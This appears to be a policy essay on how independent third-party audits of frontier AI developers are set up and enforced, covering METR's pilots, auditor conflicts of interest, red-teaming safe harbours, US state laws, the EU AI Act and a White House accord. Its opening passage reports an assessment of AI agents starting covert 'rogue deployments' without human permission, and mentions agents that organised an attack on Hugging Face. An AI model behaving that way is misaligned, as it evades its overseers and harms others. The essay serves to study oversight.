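METR is a good test case for auditor independence because it has disclosed many of its compromises. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw records of their reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop, a limit it expected to weaken substantially within months.

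The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements. But each company could leave the pilot silently, even after METR had prepared a private report on that company. Each could also redact or anonymise its non-public information, and METR told readers about these changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it needs strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

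Leaving out a weak claim is normal editorial practice, though an auditor might judge the same claim differently if it concerned a company whose goodwill did not matter. It is more worrying that a company could leave without readers knowing it had taken part, since one with bad results would have had the most reason to do so. Still, METR published an uncomfortable conclusion about all four companies, and its warning began to look fairly restrained two months later, when OpenAI's agents organised the attack on Hugging Face.

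A more hostile assessment came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR also has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

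Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies but uses their models for free, a benefit that may be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR but admits to having no proof.

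METR does have safeguards. Its website says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, and discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It also examines redactions. In March, when reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they were material. It was also able to disclose how much Anthropic had redacted from the November study.

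These safeguards have not always prevented the company from editing the auditor's text. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final version. The terms for METR's embedded team, which Anthropic announced a month after Gyges's essay, are better because they give Anthropic no veto over publication. Anthropic now says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second, since much of its work requires the companies' models and data.

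An auditor with limited independence can still criticise a company, as METR did when it publicly faulted Anthropic's February case on automated research. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's account. The objection about staff numbers is also weaker than it sounds, because auditors always work from samples. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot compel it to do anything, so calling the arrangement bank supervision is misleading. METR made a similar point about its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces its statement that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

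Imperfect access is better than none as long as it does not replace stronger oversight. If governments decide not to appoint their own inspectors because METR is already there, the public could end up worse off.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the industry. Apollo Research, now a public benefit corporation, may end up selling its monitoring tools to the AI companies it assesses. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and the two formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Accenture's position looks uncomfortably like Andersen's at Enron. One of OpenAI's four new assessors is Goodfire, whose role Mowshowitz describes as close to contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

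### Scrutiny that companies do not commission

Some outside groups assess AI companies without being invited to. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has called for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts uses public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to grade each company from A to F in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five companies scored above a D.

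It is hard to tell whether these grades change companies' behaviour. Elon Musk's company xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, a month after an earlier edition gave it a D, but it had already promised one at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

Raters who rely on public information also have to decide how to score practices that a company hasn't disclosed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describes the dilemma in notes on third-party risk assessment. If raters make their best guess, a company that is doing worse than they expect gains by keeping quiet. If they assume the worst, the company can dismiss the rating as ignorant. AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, marked Google down on security because it had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the scorecard less credible as a result. But outsiders can risk offending companies. Shlegeris says that losing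 official relationships with AI companies would disappoint Redwood but not threaten its existence.

There is better evidence that outsiders can change companies' behaviour when they measure something specific. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, working without the makers' involvement, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and published each company's results. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test about a year later in *Actionable Auditing*. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. The rate for Amazon, which the first audit had not included, was 31%. The comparison suggests that public embarrassment worked, though it was not a randomised experiment. It also helped that anyone with labelled photographs could repeat the measurement.

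Researchers who test language models by trying to get around their safeguards may face legal trouble or lose their accounts, because companies' terms often forbid this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. It also asks them to protect these researchers from account suspensions, with an independent way to appeal. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter.

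OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft, though it left the scope unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. Such promises would make it safer to look for dangerous behaviour in public models, but would not let anyone examine unreleased ones.

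## What obliges companies to accept audits and act on the results?

No law in the United States yet requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require it, from January 2028. Until then, American companies accept audits voluntarily and decide for themselves what to do about the findings. Apollo Research's theory of change, by contrast, assumed that particular findings would trigger particular actions.

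### State laws

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required these developers to write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down, and banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was complying with the bill. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits.

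The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the full report. A bad finding would have given the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, and a court could then have ordered the company to stop, but the finding alone would not have blocked a release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was to which models it covered, not to the audits. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

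Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A July draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only from 2030, to check them against their own safety protocols. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill in September. The final law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but a company that uses none can meet the disclosure rule by saying so. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

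Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that they use only internally. From 1 January 2028, they must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with this part of the law. The bill sets criteria for the auditor's independence, including financial ones, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must report whether the company complied and make recommendations, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026).

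The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that the company writes much of the standard it is audited against. The law lists topics that the framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. A company that promises little could pass easily, while a safer company that promises more might fail. An auditor could also confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without asking whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model.

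The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Even for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. DLA Piper found no explicit right for the state to see the unredacted audit report, which SB 1047 would have given California. Publication may therefore do more than the fines to make companies act, since customers and investors would notice a report that a company had broken its own safety rules.

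### The arguments over mandatory audits

Opponents of mandatory audits say that there are too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards for them to apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes both points and adds that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are difficult to compare. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. A law that forces companies to buy audits before anyone knows how to do them well may mostly produce certificates that are poor evidence of safety.

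Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers also clarified what qualifications auditors need and delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028. Didech is probably right about the audits Illinois requires, because accounting firms have long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. They have much less experience of judging whether a model is concealing its aims.

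Cost is a weaker objection for companies with revenues above $500 million. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a basic audit is $600,000, or 0.12% of that revenue, although staff time and delays would add to it. The cost would weigh more heavily on a start-up. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that audit requirements could force a young company to pay to proceed just as it reaches the frontier.

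The risk of leaks is harder to dismiss, because a stolen model or training method could increase catastrophic risk. The Illinois amendments added protocols for protecting proprietary information, but strict protocols could also keep auditors from seeing the evidence they most need.

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that companies cannot credibly assess their own safety work while they race to release products. A company that delays a model after a bad audit may lose customers to a rival that never commissioned one. A law that applies to every company reduces this disadvantage. Companies with the least to hide also tend to be the ones that volunteer for audits. The shortage of auditors may persist until there is a law, because few firms will train specialists for a service that nobody has to buy.

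Khan suggests that government staff could get around the shortage by assessing frontier developers directly. Private assessors are useful when there are too many companies for a government to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Direct assessment might be quicker to set up, and the assessors would not depend on the companies for fees. Government staff would also have easier access to the classified information that some tests need. However, the government would still have to hire experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

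### The European Union

The European Union imposes legal duties on frontier developers, with stronger penalties than any American state. Its AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

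The Act does not clearly require anyone outside the company to do the testing. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany the binding articles, refers to "internal or independent external testing." People disputed this choice while experts appointed by the European Commission drafted a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. A March 2025 draft would have made outside assessment before release the default. Large companies, including Google and Meta, complained during the drafting that the code went beyond the Act's requirements. Supporters of outside assessment replied that a company's own tests were not enough for the most dangerous systems.

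The final code, published in July 2025, still required outside evaluation but allowed two exemptions. A company does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and cannot find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

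Exempting companies that search for an auditor and fail to find one is a reasonable response to the shortage of auditors, but companies could abuse the exemption by offering unattractive terms. The exemption for similar models is more worrying, because the company initially judges the similarity itself, and a new model may differ from the old one in a way that the company misses but an outsider would have noticed.

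Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Act has given the Commission power to enforce these duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On paper this comes closest to Apollo Research's assumption, since a public authority can choose the assessor and act on the result. But the Commission evaluates a model only when it sees a reason to, such as a warning from its scientific panel, and the Act has no equivalent of Illinois's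 annual audit.

### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

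The board committee is useful because it gives someone senior the job of dealing with a bad finding. But its members are still directors of the company, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

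The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By then SpaceX was representing xAI, which it had bought earlier in the year. According to Stan, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the January deadline.

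Under this timetable, the companies hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could use that month to help write sensible standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Desai, the Schellman chief executive, warns about this conflict. She also says the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. And because the auditors have no deadline for finishing, a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

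Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, also wants rules for auditors. He argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect the public and keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai and Sullivan both sell audits, and strict accreditation requirements could bring their firms business, but they describe the gaps accurately. The problem dates back to at least 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. O'Brien and Miller reported then that the promises did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

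*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, named no auditors. The accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps satisfy the promise without adding any scrutiny, by counting the outside teams they have already let in.

### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic first asked for outside testing and later for government power to block deployment. Its March 2024 paper *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* argued that society needed trusted outsiders to test frontier systems and could not rely on companies to govern themselves. In June 2026 the company proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Amodei's September proposal for embedded evaluators was easier to carry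 out, but such evaluators can only report what they find, so they cannot replace the powers Anthropic had asked for in June.

OpenAI has accepted mandatory audits but not a veto. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that Congress rather than the states should regulate frontier AI. Its blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their safety frameworks, internal controls and governance. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would also certify outside assessors for periodic technical reviews of matters such as security and companies' internal use of powerful models.

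Under the same blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Companies would have to publish the findings and their responses, and could still be liable for severe harm. Both would give companies a real reason to act on the findings, though Khan points out that a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

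OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did this before the federal system was working, companies could face neither state nor federal requirements for a time. Illinois's audit requirement might end before the first audit took place. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but it is still a discussion draft.

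The plan also depends on CAISI being independent enough to judge assessors' independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff could influence certification, they could favour lenient assessors or exclude critical ones.

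Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. It signed the European code in 2025, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slow approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Its latest commitment is the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report is similarly cautious. It supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, and describes companies as choosing when to involve assessors and how deeply. It says that assessors can confirm a company's results, test its claims by different methods or supply missing expertise. All of these could be valuable, but a company that controls the timing and depth of an assessment can also avoid questions it would rather not answer.

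The companies' support for audits may be partly self-interested. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can, and a single federal standard would spare them a different audit in each state. This is a reason to look closely at the parts of the proposals that would burden the companies most, such as a power to stop a release, though it does not make the proposals bad.

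### Public opinion

Polls suggest that people favor independent testing. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. When Gallup asked who should run safety tests and evaluations of AI, 72% chose independent experts. The question did not cover whether the law should require such tests or what should happen when a model fails.

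A British survey dealt more directly with enforcement. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024 and found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The question did not specify who would identify the risk.

Specialists also favoured audits in a 2023 survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues. They surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models. The sample was small, the researchers chose whom to invite, and the statement was about good practice, not legal requirements.

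Wording can greatly change poll results. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described SB 1047 to Californians as a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions, and found 70% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency, heavy fines for start-ups and possible job losses, and found 28% in favour. Neither question mentioned the bill's annual audits.

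Most respondents have probably never thought about what an AI audit involves, and they give up nothing by agreeing with a safety measure in a survey. Their answers do not show whether they would accept a long delay to a product they wanted, or whether they take "independent experts" to mean a government laboratory, a university or an accounting firm that the developer pays.
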